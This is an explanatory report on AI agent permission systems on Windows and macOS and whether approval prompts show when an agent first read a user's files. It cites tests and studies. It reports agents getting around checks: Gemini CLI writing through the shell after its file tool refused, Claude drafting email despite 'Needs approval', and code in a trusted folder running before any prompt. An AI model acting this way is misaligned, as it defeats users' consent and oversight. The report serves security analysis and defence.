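How much this shows depends on the container and its settings. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes several types of container. A session container has its own account, desktop and clipboard, so an agent inside it wouldn't get the account number the user copied at 13:50. Other arrangements confine the agent less. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes one in which the agent runs in the user's own session, and its tool calls and code can run inside containers.

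Clubic also describes three modes. "Enforcement" blocks anything outside the list, and "Learning" does the same while recording the attempts. "Permissive" records such attempts but lets them through, unless another Windows protection stops them. Developers use "Permissive" mode to find out what an agent needs before they write stricter rules. A user who learns only that an agent "runs in a container" therefore doesn't know whether the container would have blocked a read of the tax file.

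Codex and OpenClaw already support these containers, and Anthropic plans to add support in Claude Code, according to Infobae's *Microsoft habilitó que Copilot busque, ordene y envíe archivos propios* (2026). An agent with this support can run in a container, but the user would still have to find out whether it does.

Infobae also reports that Microsoft plans to release a new version of Copilot over the coming months, with separate switches for reading files and recent activity, for acting in Windows and for using models on the computer itself. In Microsoft's demonstration, an executive asked Copilot to answer his accountant's request for tax documents. The agent searched several folders, renamed the files it found, compressed them and wrote an email with the archive attached. It then showed a prompt that concerned only the email, and waited for his approval before sending it. In the new version,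 finding the files would depend on the switch for reading, and renaming them on the switch for acting in Windows.

### The rules side by side

The last column gives what the documents leave open before the grant, which is not evidence that an agent used it.

| Product and date of documents | Who enforces the grant | Scope | How long it lasts | How to withdraw it | What may be accessible before it |
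|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use, October and November 2026 | Claude's own program | One application, at a fixed level of control | The session, or 30 minutes in sessions started by Dispatch | End the session; on the desktop, the denied list blocks new requests | Files that the session's settings allow; anything visible on the screen, according to the help page |
| Codex computer use, May and June 2026 | Codex's own program | One application and the files open in it | With "Always allow", until the user removes it; otherwise not stated | Remove the application in Codex's settings | Files and commands that the conversation's settings allow; no unapproved applications, according to OpenAI |
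| OpenClaw on macOS, November 2026 | macOS for system permissions, OpenClaw for its switches | A whole capability, such as Computer Control | Until the user withdraws it or macOS no longer recognises the program | Turn off the switch, or remove the macOS permission | The screen, if Screen Recording is on and the request is for another permission |
| Windows agent workspace, December 2025 | Windows | Six personal folders together | Depends on whether the user chose "Allow Always" or "Ask every time" | Change the agent's settings, or turn off the feature | Applications installed for all users; folders open to all users |
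| Microsoft Execution Containers, October 2026 | The container, under a policy outside the agent's control | Files and network addresses on the policy's list | As long as the policy allows it | The developer or administrator changes the policy | Nothing outside the list in Enforcement mode; possibly more in Permissive mode |

### Whether any developer promises that nothing was read earlier

None of these documents contains a promise that the agent read nothing before the user approved access. Three statements come close.

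OpenAI's description is the most useful because it covers what Codex can see as well as what it can do. If Codex sees only allowed applications, and the user had not allowed the spreadsheet application before 14:05, Codex did not see the tax sheet through computer use before then. This rules out only access through computer use, and only if OpenAI's code works as documented.

Anthropic says on its help page that Claude asks for permission "before accessing each application". For applications, this is the order a user would hope for. But on the same page Anthropic gives the warning about anything visible on the screen and says that Claude tries connectors and the browser before using the screen, so a user can't read the sentence about applications as a statement about the tax file.

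Microsoft has the broadest wording. One of its goals for agents in Windows is that "Users approve all queries for user data as well as actions taken." If Windows met this goal, a first approval at 14:05 would rule out an earlier query. But the product described on the same page works differently. With "Allow Always", an agent can return to the six folders without asking again, and in the earlier preview build it could reach them without any consent prompt.

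The lack of a promise isn't evidence that agents read data before approval. Product documentation mostly explains what a feature does and how to set it up, so a developer whose program never looks at an unapproved window may not have thought to say so. To answer the user's question, a developer would have to specify which means of access the promise covers and for what period. For example, a developer could promise that before the first approval in any session, the program captures no images or text from an application's windows and no tool opens the application's files. Anthropic could not currently promise the part about files for Claude Code, which can read files without approval. Even a complete promise would describe only the intended behaviour, and products sometimes behave differently from their documentation.

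## Tests of whether access is blocked before consent

To test whether a file is blocked before the user consents, someone has to try to read it before then. Howard Oakley, who writes about Macs on The Eclectic Light Company's website, did this on macOS in April 2026. Three groups of security researchers ran related tests on AI coding agents the same year.

Oakley used Insent, a small application he wrote for the purpose, with separate buttons for different ways of opening a text file. Insent is an ordinary application rather than an agent, but it has no special privileges, so an agent's program on the same Mac should face the same checks when it tries to read a folder.

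### Consent and intent on macOS

According to Oakley's *Last Week on My Mac* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2026), whether an application needs consent to open a document in a protected folder, such as Documents, depends on who picks the document. If the user picks it, for instance in an Open dialog or by double-clicking it, macOS treats this as intent and lets the application read it without asking. If the application picks it, macOS shows a prompt asking for the user's consent. Oakley's reason for requiring consent is that people don't want a page layout program looking through their tax returns, even if the ordinary file permissions would let it.

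Both rules could apply to the same agent's program. If the user chooses the invoices folder in the standard file panel, macOS treats that choice as intent. If the agent then looks for receipts elsewhere in Documents, macOS should ask for consent, unless an earlier grant covers that folder.

Oakley's *Privacy* article of 8 April for The Eclectic Light Company follows a consent request through the Mac's system log. When Insent asks for a list of the files in Documents, a system service holds the request while TCC, the part of macOS that manages privacy permissions, checks whether to allow it. TCC first checks whether Insent has Full Disk Access, a broad permission that covers all the protected folders. If it doesn't, TCC looks for an earlier decision about Insent and the Documents folder. If there is one, TCC allows or blocks the request accordingly, without a prompt. Otherwise, the prompt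 appears.

A macOS prompt about Documents is better evidence than an agent's own prompt about a spreadsheet application that access was blocked before consent. The macOS prompt means the program has neither Full Disk Access nor current consent for that folder. It doesn't rule out earlier consent, because the prompt reappears if the user removes the program's entry from the settings.

In the run Oakley recorded, macOS blocked access by this route until the user consented. Insent requested the list at 1.205 seconds on the log's clock, and TCC started the prompt less than 0.06 seconds later. After Oakley clicked "Allow", the permission came through at 3.799 seconds, and Insent opened a text file about 0.01 seconds later. When Oakley switched the permission off and tried again, Insent got neither the list nor a file.

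TCC checks the application at the head of the chain that started a request, which for a command-line agent is the terminal application it runs in. *Privacy* (The Eclectic Light Company, 7 April 2026) warns that giving Terminal Full Disk Access also gives it to every command tool that runs in Terminal's shell. On 6 October, The Eclectic Light Company asked whether users should give Full Disk Access to AI agents that have their own applications, such as those in Meta's Muse app.

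### Which locations macOS protects

Oakley couldn't find a complete and current list of protected locations from Apple, so he tested them one at a time on macOS 26.4. The table combines the results in The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* article of 15 April 2026 with later details from its *Privacy* article of 20 April.

| Location | Can a program read a file it chose itself? | Can it write a file there? | Other findings |
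|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, Documents, Downloads | Only with consent | Yes | The settings have a switch for each folder |
| iCloud Drive | Only with consent | Yes | Oakley found no switch for withdrawing consent |
| Network drives, and removable drives connected well after login | Only with consent | Only with consent | Consent to one also covers the other |
| External drives that connect automatically at start-up | Yes | Yes | macOS doesn't appear to count them as removable |
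| Other standard folders in the user's home folder | Yes, as far as he could find | Yes, as far as he could find | Photos and some applications' databases have separate controls |
| Time Machine backups | No | No, they are read-only | |

Whether macOS shows a prompt before a program reads the tax file therefore depends on where the user keeps the file. If it is on an external drive that was already connected when the Mac started, an ordinary program could probably read it without a prompt. The same may be true if it is in a "Taxes" folder that the user created directly in the home folder, although Oakley reports only on the standard folders there. In either case, the lack of a macOS prompt would be little evidence that no program had read the file.

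Consent to iCloud Drive access appears to last indefinitely. Someone who clicked "Allow" for an agent's program would have no switch to turn off access and no entry in the list of files and folders to remind them that they had granted it.

For the three common folders, the rule restricts reading but not writing. If an agent has saved a new summary in Documents, that doesn't show it could read anything else there. By contrast, Claude Code's own rules require approval to edit a file but not to read one. On a Mac, both sets of rules can apply to the same file.

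### Access that the settings show as switched off

On 10 April, in The Eclectic Light Company's *Why you can’t trust Privacy & Security*, Oakley described how Insent could read files in Documents while the Mac's settings showed that it had no access. The main steps were:

1. Insent picked a file in Documents, macOS asked for consent and the user allowed it.
2. The user switched off Insent's access to Documents in the settings. Insent tried again and could no longer list the folder.
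3. The user chose the Documents folder in a file panel, and Insent read a file from it. This is access by intent, which the switch doesn't affect.
4. The user went back to the first button, which makes Insent pick a file by itself. This now worked without a prompt, although the switch was still off.

In the fourth step, choosing one folder had given Insent continuing access to files the user had not individually selected. Suppose the owner of the tax file refused an agent access to Documents last week, but at 13:00 today chose the Documents folder in a file panel so the agent could find the invoices. At 14:05 the settings would still show access as off, although the agent's program could have been reading files in Documents for an hour. This access is limited to the chosen folder. When the user chose Desktop or Downloads instead, Documents remained blocked.

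Ten days later, Oakley proposed an explanation on The Eclectic Light Company, which he presents as his own interpretation because Apple has documented so little of the mechanism. When the user chooses a folder, macOS attaches a record to it that identifies the application that may use the folder. The next time that application requests the folder's contents, the kernel finds the record and allows the request without involving TCC. TCC therefore logs no decision, and the settings don't change because they display only TCC's decisions. Oakley considers this a feature of access by intent, not a bug.

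In Oakley's tests, macOS logged the click in the file panel as a request for screen capture, which Insent never makes, so a search for requests about the Documents folder would miss it. The only log entries about the read itself were ones Oakley had programmed Insent to write, and another program might not write any.

The Eclectic Light Company's *The MACL extended attribute* (2026) examines the records attached to the folders. Each entry has 18 bytes, two for a header and 16 for an identifier, which leaves no room for a date. macOS gives every application a new identifier when the Mac restarts. Access by intent therefore ends with a restart, and Oakley's first conclusion, that removing it also took a command in Terminal, was too pessimistic. The new identifiers also make it impossible to match an old entry to an application, so after a restart the Documents folder could still carry a record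 that some application got access by intent, but the user could not tell which one.

However, a commenter on *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access* reports that neither the command nor a restart removed the access, and that they had to start the Mac from another disk and delete the record. This is one person's experience, and the comment gives no macOS version, but it is a reason to check again after restarting.

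It is unclear how often this happens in normal use. Oakley says that most applications seem to ask for access to protected folders as they start, before the user has chosen anything, but that many users report applications that can apparently read Documents without appearing in the settings. An agent that first asks the user to choose a working folder would follow the sequence in his demonstration more closely than most applications do.

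Apple has since released macOS 27 (Golden Gate), which came out on 14 September 2026 and had reached 27.2.1 by 9 November, according to The Eclectic Light Company. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* describes two changes to its privacy protection. Apple moved the user's database of privacy decisions so that an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer modify it. An agent with Full Disk Access therefore has one less way to change the rules meant to restrict it. macOS 27 also protects the data folders of more applications. The Firefox folder, for example, became inaccessible from Terminal. The Eclectic Light Company reported on 18 November that a test version of 27.3 has a new approach to Full Disk Access. These changes don't settle whether choosing a folder still overrides a switched-off permission, so the Insent result is firm only for macOS 26.4.

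### Agents that check one tool and not another

The macOS checks sit outside the application. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues investigated the checks inside AI agents. They looked for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, such as file permissions and memory limits, and found none for 65 of them. Another 26 had a counterpart whose protection depends on the model following an instruction, or on a check that another path bypasses. The remaining 25 had working counterparts, of which 11 behaved much as they do in an operating system and 14 had changed in an important way.

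Most of these verdicts come from reading documentation, source code and earlier papers. Thirteen experiments then tested 25 of the mechanisms on three command-line programming agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms and made it more precise for 7. The verdict changed for the other 2, which had seemed to be missing but were found to exist with weak protection. The researchers picked mechanisms that they could test safely and that the documentation left unclear. Because the sample wasn't random, the 16 matches out of 25 can't be used to estimate how many of the other verdicts are right.

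Each run started in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files. In some runs, a script issued the agent's tool calls in place of a model, to test whether the program would block an action regardless of what a model decided. In others, a real model made the decisions, and the researchers repeated each of these set-ups five times. They judged the outcome from the state of the container because the agent's own account could be wrong. They counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it.

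One of the seven refined results concerns the limit on which files an agent can touch. Li and colleagues expected from the documentation that this limit would exist only as an instruction to the model. The experiments showed that code enforces it, but separately in each tool. In Gemini CLI's most permissive mode, the file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but the shell tool wrote to the same place. When a real model ran the agent, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

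A check on the whole process would have blocked the shell too, because it applies to requests from any tool. In their less permissive modes, Codex CLI has such a check, a sandbox that the kernel enforces, while Claude Code relies on an approval prompt. In the most permissive mode, a shell command could write outside the project folder under all three agents.

#### What this means for reading

The file experiment tested writes, so applying its results to the tax file is partly an inference. The inference seems reasonable because the UT Austin slides describe the same weakness for reads in Claude Code. However, the containers had no macOS folder prompts. On a Mac, a shell command that got past the agent's own checks could still trigger a TCC prompt.

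The closest experiment on reading involved environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords or access keys. Under all three agents, one process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. When the researchers asked a real model to read a secret stored there, Codex CLI printed it in all five runs and Claude Code in four of five. Gemini CLI masked the secret before printing it in every run.

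Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's behaviour, since none of the programs prevented the read. Masking hides the key from anyone else who can see the screen, but it doesn't block access. A user who saw only asterisks could not tell from them whether the model had received the key.

An experiment on network access shows how easily a tester can mistake an agent that doesn't try to connect for one that is blocked. When a script controlled the agents, a shell command could reach an internal network address under all three. With real models, Codex CLI reached it in five of five runs, Gemini CLI in one of five and Claude Code in none, because Claude Code's model didn't try. If the researchers had tested only with real models, Claude Code would have seemed to block the connection. Similarly, an agent that opens only invoices all afternoon may have been unable to open the tax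 file or may have had no reason to.

Five runs are also too few to establish that something never happens. If it happens in none of the five, the usual 95% interval for the true rate still extends up to 43%. If it happens in all five, the interval starts at 57%. The scripted runs don't have this problem, since they give the same result each time.

#### Approvals that carry over

An agent can start sub-agents to do part of the work. Li and colleagues tested whether a sub-agent could write outside the project folder in three permission modes on each of the three products. In all 45 runs, it could do so exactly when the agent that started it could. So if the user has given the main agent broad permission, any sub-agent it starts probably has that permission too.

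When a user resumes a saved session, the agents load the earlier conversation but do not restore the permission mode. If the agent read the tax file in a mode that doesn't ask for approval, and the user later resumes the session in the normal mode, the next permission prompt would look like a first request, even though the figures could already be in the model's context.

The study also tested automatic reviewers, which are models that decide for the user whether to allow an action. The researchers sent Claude Code's and Codex CLI's reviewers five kinds of faulty response, including empty replies and dropped connections. In all ten combinations of reviewer and fault, the agent's program blocked the action after one to three minutes of retries. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires this blocking. The test doesn't measure how well the reviewers judge harmful requests,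 because the researchers sent them only harmless actions. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30 of these, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it.

### Access around the approval prompt

Two security companies have tested what AI agents do when they are supposed to ask for permission. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, found that some AI coding assistants read or wrote files before the user approved, or without asking for approval. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt*, published in August 2026, found that code from a project could run in Codex and Claude Code as soon as the user trusted the folder, before they typed a request.

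Given the Datadog finding, a user who dates the start of access from their first message may be dating it too late. In the tax-file case, code that came with the folder could have started when the user trusted it at 13:00, before the first message about the invoices at perhaps 13:02, and the conversation with the model might contain no trace of it. The risk is greatest with a folder that someone else prepared, such as a project downloaded from the internet. Datadog advises treating the decision to trust such a folder like running its set-up program, and opening unfamiliar folders in a disposable environment without sensitive passwords or keys. Invoices the user scanned and filed personally are much less of a concern.

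Wiz tested six products and reported its findings to their developers. Amazon, Google and Cursor released fixes. By 8 July, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but not announced a fix. Anthropic rejected the report about Claude Code, which led to a disagreement about what an approval means.

Anthropic argued that the user makes two decisions. They confirm that they trust the folder when they start Claude Code in it, and they later approve the particular action in a prompt. In the words of Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, a user who has done both "owns that decision". Anthropic considers deceptive content in a trusted folder to be outside the threats that Claude Code is meant to protect against.

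Wiz accepts that this position is coherent but replies that informed consent needs accurate information. The prompt it saw in Claude Code didn't identify the file that the edit would really change, even though the model's reasoning had identified the problem. In Wiz's view, the user had formally agreed but couldn't make a meaningful decision. Wiz doesn't claim to have settled who is responsible, but notes that most of the large companies involved treated the problem as a vulnerability.

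It is also unclear when Claude Code began warning users in this situation. Wiz first wrote that current versions, from 2.1.173 on, show the warning, and that Anthropic had declined to comment on whether the report had led to the change. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning came from an internal security review and had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report. Anthropic also said that the refusal to comment had been an automatic reply. However, Wiz's list of products gives 2.1.42 for Claude Code. If Wiz tested that version, the warning should already have been there, so the two accounts conflict. Anthropic may be right about the release date, and the warning may have failed to appear in the case Wiz tried, but neither company says so.

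Anthropic added a warning of the kind Wiz had recommended, even though it doesn't think the product has to protect users in this case. The two companies still disagree about responsibility, but that doesn't affect what the owner of the tax file can learn from their approval at 14:05. A user can't use a prompt to date access to a file if the prompt names a different file or appears after the action. Wiz says that a confirmation should block an action until the user approves it, and that some products had in effect made it an undo button, which can't reverse a read.

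### Testing computer use before an app approval

None of these tests measured what a computer-use product reads before the user approves an application. Insent isn't an agent, and Wiz and Datadog tested coding tools. Li and colleagues left computer-use agents out of their survey and ran the three products from the command line rather than through their interactive interfaces. Their results can't show whether a screenshot of one application includes part of another.

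Much of their method would still apply. A tester could put a made-up phrase in a spreadsheet, leave the phrase visible on the screen and approve only a different application. A script could then request screenshots and window text through the agent's tools. Li and colleagues passed all traffic between each agent and the model through a relay on the same machine. With a similar relay, the tester could check whether the phrase, or an image showing it, was being sent to the model. The file and shell tools would need separate tests.

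This would show what the model receives, but not anything the program captured and then removed on the Mac, because only the result would reach the relay. To test for that, someone would have to monitor the program's requests to macOS for images and window text, or read its source code.

A test with a real model in control would need many more than five runs. The tester would need 73 runs in a row without a read to bring the upper end of the 95% interval below 5%. Each permission mode, and background mode on the Mac, would need its own series.

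The results would also go out of date quickly. Claude Code was at version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, and Li and colleagues tested 2.1.289 later the same year. A release a few weeks after a test could fix a flaw the tester had found or weaken a check that had worked. To learn something about 14:05 on a particular day, the user would need a test of the version their computer had at the time, with the same settings.

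## How permissions behave in use and how people decide on them

A user who knows the documented rules can still misread a prompt, because permissions don't always work as a product's settings suggest. In late May and early June 2026, Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington checked this for *How Agents Ask for Permission* by examining five commercial agents: the chat modes of Claude and ChatGPT, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model controls a remote browser.

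The researchers set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account. If an agent let users grant permissions, they granted a few, such as access to a test Gmail account or a local folder. They then gave the agent tasks that needed this access, repeated the tasks under every available setting, and withdrew the permissions to check whether the agent lost access.

### Permissions that bypass or outlast the prompt

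In Claude's chat mode, each permission can be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the permission for drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the request was marked as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They got the same result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

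Michael and Roesner conclude that a model sometimes reviews actions under the "Needs approval" setting without the user being told. The log shows that the program skipped the approval, but not what made that decision, and Claude's explanation of its own program is weak evidence. The user had asked for an email, so the draft was probably welcome. But someone who selects "Needs approval" and sees a first prompt at 14:05 would assume that Claude hadn't used that service earlier, and this result makes that assumption unsafe. The paper's example is a draft, so it doesn't establish that Claude also reads private data without approval.

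Cowork asked for permission properly, but its permissions lasted too long. The researchers found no way to withdraw access within the application once the user had let Cowork read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions still had theirs when the researchers reopened them from the history. Cowork's warning had suggested that starting a new task would end the permission.

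Suppose the owner of the tax file gave Cowork access to Documents on Monday, and a new session asks for the same folder on Tuesday at 14:05. The prompt correctly reflects that the new session has no access yet. But if the owner had reopened Monday's session at 13:30 on Tuesday, that session could have read the tax file without asking. To rule this out, the owner would have to check every session in the history.

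As far as the researchers could tell, users could permanently withdraw Cowork's folder access only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the application. The operating system's controls may not be reliable, because Oakley's test application could still read the Documents folder on macOS 26.4 while the settings showed its access as off.

In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers could not set any permission policy for the remote browser. The agent took actions without asking, such as accessing Gmail, that needed permission in chat mode. If a user had emailed a tax file to an accountant, chat mode's first prompt for access to Gmail would not show whether the agent had already opened that email.

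Codex was more transparent. An explicit setting controlled its automatic reviewer. The setting was off by default, and a user who turned it on could turn it off again at any time. It covered every tool in the session, so a user could not let the reviewer handle shell commands and still make the decisions about email themselves.

The study also surveyed 21 permission systems that researchers and developers proposed between 2024 and 2026. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two others learned new rules from the user's answers but had no way to undo them. Commercial agents were generally better at letting users change or withdraw permissions, despite the problem with Cowork. Zhang and Wang's separate survey of 18 web agents found missing or deceptive options for withdrawal. It also found that the permission that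 took effect could be broader than the one the user selected.

Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from outside, and they ran only a few tasks on agents from two companies. They also warn that agents change quickly and may behave differently from one run to the next. The paper cites sources as late as October 2026 but reports no tests after that summer and no reply from Anthropic. Its findings about Claude and Cowork hold for that summer's versions, but it is unknown whether later versions behave the same way.

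### How software practitioners keep track of an agent

Even when a product asks for permission, the user's answer depends on what they think the agent is doing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. They asked how people understand an agent's actions, decide on its requests and oversee it afterwards. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so only 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

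In the survey, 73.0% of respondents thought they fully understood their agent's behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees, who discussed it at more length, described a partial understanding or none. People mostly base their understanding of an agent on what they can inspect. Among survey respondents, 73.9% review the changes it makes and 67.0% check its reasoning trace or logs.

Reviewing changes doesn't show what the agent read, however, and only 26.2% said they watch which files it reads. One interviewee trusted the tool but still wondered what it had accessed, and wanted a picture of the file system showing "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw".

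Users also look less closely at requests for read access. In the survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only permissions than other kinds, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Yet 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A request to read a Documents folder that contains tax records is both a read-only request and a request for sensitive data. A user might approve it as harmless, but would have refused if the prompt had mentioned the tax records.

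People tend to stop monitoring an agent once the work becomes routine or urgent. About two in five respondents let the agent run with little monitoring, and 31.8% pay less attention after it has performed reliably. One interviewee said that if they had three hours to deliver, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another found the individual permission messages easy to understand, but after switching them off, they were no longer sure what the agent was doing. Someone who closely watched the first ten minutes of the invoice task may therefore know very little about what the agent did in the remaining 55 minutes.

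A refusal can also achieve less than the user expects. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and carried on with the task. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that users often want an agent to look for another way, and that doing so doesn't prove it broke a rule. But if a user clicks "Deny" on the spreadsheet prompt, the agent may still be able to get the figures another way.

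All of this comes from self-reports by volunteers who work with software. It is better evidence of how such people see their own habits than of how often an agent reads something without being noticed.

### When people approve reads the task doesn't need

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) directly recorded the decisions of 113 people who didn't work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 scripted actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, including reading recent bank transactions and private messages.

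One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote rules for four categories, such as spending money or accessing private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The table shows how often the two unnecessary reads went ahead. The counts in the last row include two people whose rule allowed such reads without a prompt.

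| How the group made decisions | Bank transactions read | Private messages read |
|---|---|---|
| The participant decided on every action | 12 of 34 (35%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| A model let some actions through and passed on the rest | 18 of 44 (41%) | 19 of 44 (43%) |
| The participant wrote rules in advance | 17 of 35 (49%) | 19 of 35 (54%) |

In the second group, the model referred all seven unnecessary actions to the user, so the user had approved every one that went ahead. The third group mostly put off deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the prompts came, they approved two thirds of these actions. Across all seven unnecessary actions, their rules blocked about 20 percentage points less than action-by-action approval did. They were no stricter despite seeing fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18.

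The study was an 11-minute simulation with no real bank accounts at stake, so people may have clicked more freely than they normally would. Yan also assigned the later recruits only to the third group, which weakens the comparison between groups. Even so, at least a third of each group let an assistant read private data it didn't need. An approval in the history is evidence that the user clicked "Allow", but much weaker evidence that the agent needed the data or that the user thought about the choice long enough to remember it later.

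### Predicting what the user would allow

One proposed remedy is to let software learn a user's preferences and answer most requests itself. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant for their study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. For each kind of data, participants chose to share it always, share it this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share it. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need.

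People often failed to spot the unnecessary data. They shared it about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and still shared it 38% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary.

The researchers then built a predictor that combined a language model with collaborative filtering, a technique used in many film recommendations that looks for people who have made similar choices. The language model received the suggestions from collaborative filtering, the user's earlier decisions, and details such as age group and attitude to privacy.

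The combined model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but always answering "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were to share. Without any earlier decisions from the user, the model's accuracy was only 66.9%. Decisions on one to four earlier queries raised this to 77.7%. Predictions made with high confidence were 94.4% accurate, but they covered just 25.9% of requests.

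The predictor did particularly badly on the kinds of data in a tax file. It was right 81.5% of the time for finance as a whole, 61.9% for personal identification numbers and 59.1% for payment details. Most of its errors on these data were refusals of data the user would have shared, which inconvenienced users but did not expose their data. But across all kinds of data, it allowed 15.2% of the requests that users wanted to refuse. It also did badly for people whose choices varied between areas of life. For one of them, its accuracy was 49.0%, close to chance.

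The researchers trained and tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. They left out the answers of people who wanted to be asked next time, which were more than half of the total and about 59% for the tax tool. The 85.1% therefore isn't evidence that a predictor could replace the prompt for someone who wants to decide about tax data each time.

If a product used such a predictor, the user would see prompts only for requests the predictor couldn't classify with confidence. The first prompt could then come after the predictor had allowed several accesses. Training it on everyday clicks could make this worse. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or time pressure instead of a preference.

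### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses the term approval fatigue for when people get so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to the product's default of asking before commands and file changes. One interviewee in the practitioner study complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Of the survey respondents in the same study, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One third said they had become less careful over time.

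Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and OpenAI reports that the automatic reviewer in Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. Users also seem to take some decisions more seriously than others. Hyrax, a software vendor that summarised Anthropic's data, reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes.

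The better evidence comes from an Anthropic test with disguised dangerous commands, also summarised by Hyrax. People blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but people missed most of the commands even early on, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some prompts may be too hard to judge from the information they show.

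In the tax-file case, fatigue affects the user's memory as well as their judgement. If they answered 60 prompts between 13:00 and 14:05, one of those prompts may have named the tax file or a folder that contains it. A user who says "I never approved that" is therefore reporting what they remember, and only a list of the approvals could confirm it.

### The case for and against automatic reviewers

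The Codex agent works inside a sandbox and needs approval to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that, with automatic review, a separate agent decides instead of the user whether the requested action should run, and gives a reason. OpenAI describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". If the reviewer refuses, the main agent has to find a safer way or stop and ask the user.

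The strongest evidence in favour of automated review comes from the test with disguised commands. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while Anthropic's reviewer caught 937 (89%) and did not get worse as sessions went on. The reviewer should also be compared with having no permission checks, not only with a careful user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that some developers switch off the checks altogether to avoid constant prompts, and for them a reviewer adds protection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for Codex, where users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and full access.

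Reviewers also let agents work for longer without interruption. Anthropic says that users at business customers that adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Those customers chose to adopt it, so they may already have differed from the others.

The main objection is that the developers tested their own reviewers. Anthropic's claim that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure needs an independent check. Anthropic's reviewer let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and an attacker can keep adjusting a command until it passes. Michael and Roesner cite research in which adaptive attacks got past protections of this kind. Yan cites the AmPermBench test, in which the instructions were deliberately ambiguous and automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far.

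These failures matter less if something else limits the damage. OpenAI requires Codex to run inside a sandbox on OpenAI employees' computers, and its network rules block unwanted destinations. The reviewer then decides only whether to allow exceptions to limits that other code enforces.

Michael and Roesner object on grounds of control, since a user may not want an action even if a reviewer correctly judges it safe. For example, reading a tax file destroys nothing, and a reviewer could reasonably connect it with a request to sort out invoices. In Yan's study, the model referred both private reads to the participant, but it was given the exact task and only 18 actions to judge.

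On the published evidence, an automatic reviewer is probably better than a tired user at stopping dangerous commands. It also makes the prompt at 14:05 less useful for working out when access began. OpenAI says that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with its reviewer on, so the reviewer may make many decisions before the user sees a prompt. The agent may also turn to the user after the reviewer refuses a request, so a prompt can mean that the agent has already tried something else. Reads that the sandbox permits never reach the reviewer.

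Claude Code users may have gone through this change without choosing it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Pro, Max and Team users from 14 August 2026 (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*). Someone who noticed fewer prompts in late August might have thought the agent was accessing less of their data, when only the way its actions were approved had changed.

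## Which records could show what an agent read

Neither the prompt nor the user's memory reliably shows what happened before 14:05, so the user needs a record made at the time. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for companies introducing Claude, points out that a company can answer questions about the past only from records it was already keeping.

An individual user has the agent's transcript, which is the saved conversation with its tool calls and results, and whatever the operating system recorded. An organisation can also collect events through OpenTelemetry, a standard format in which programs report their activity, and download records from the developer's servers through what Anthropic and OpenAI both call a Compliance API. It can also put a separate program that keeps a log between the agent and its tools, as *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) proposes.

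| Record | Who writes it | Does it cover reads? | When does it start? | How long does it last? | Who can change or delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript on the computer | The agent's program | Yes, reads through tools | With the session, by default | Until the program or the user deletes it | The user, and sometimes the agent |
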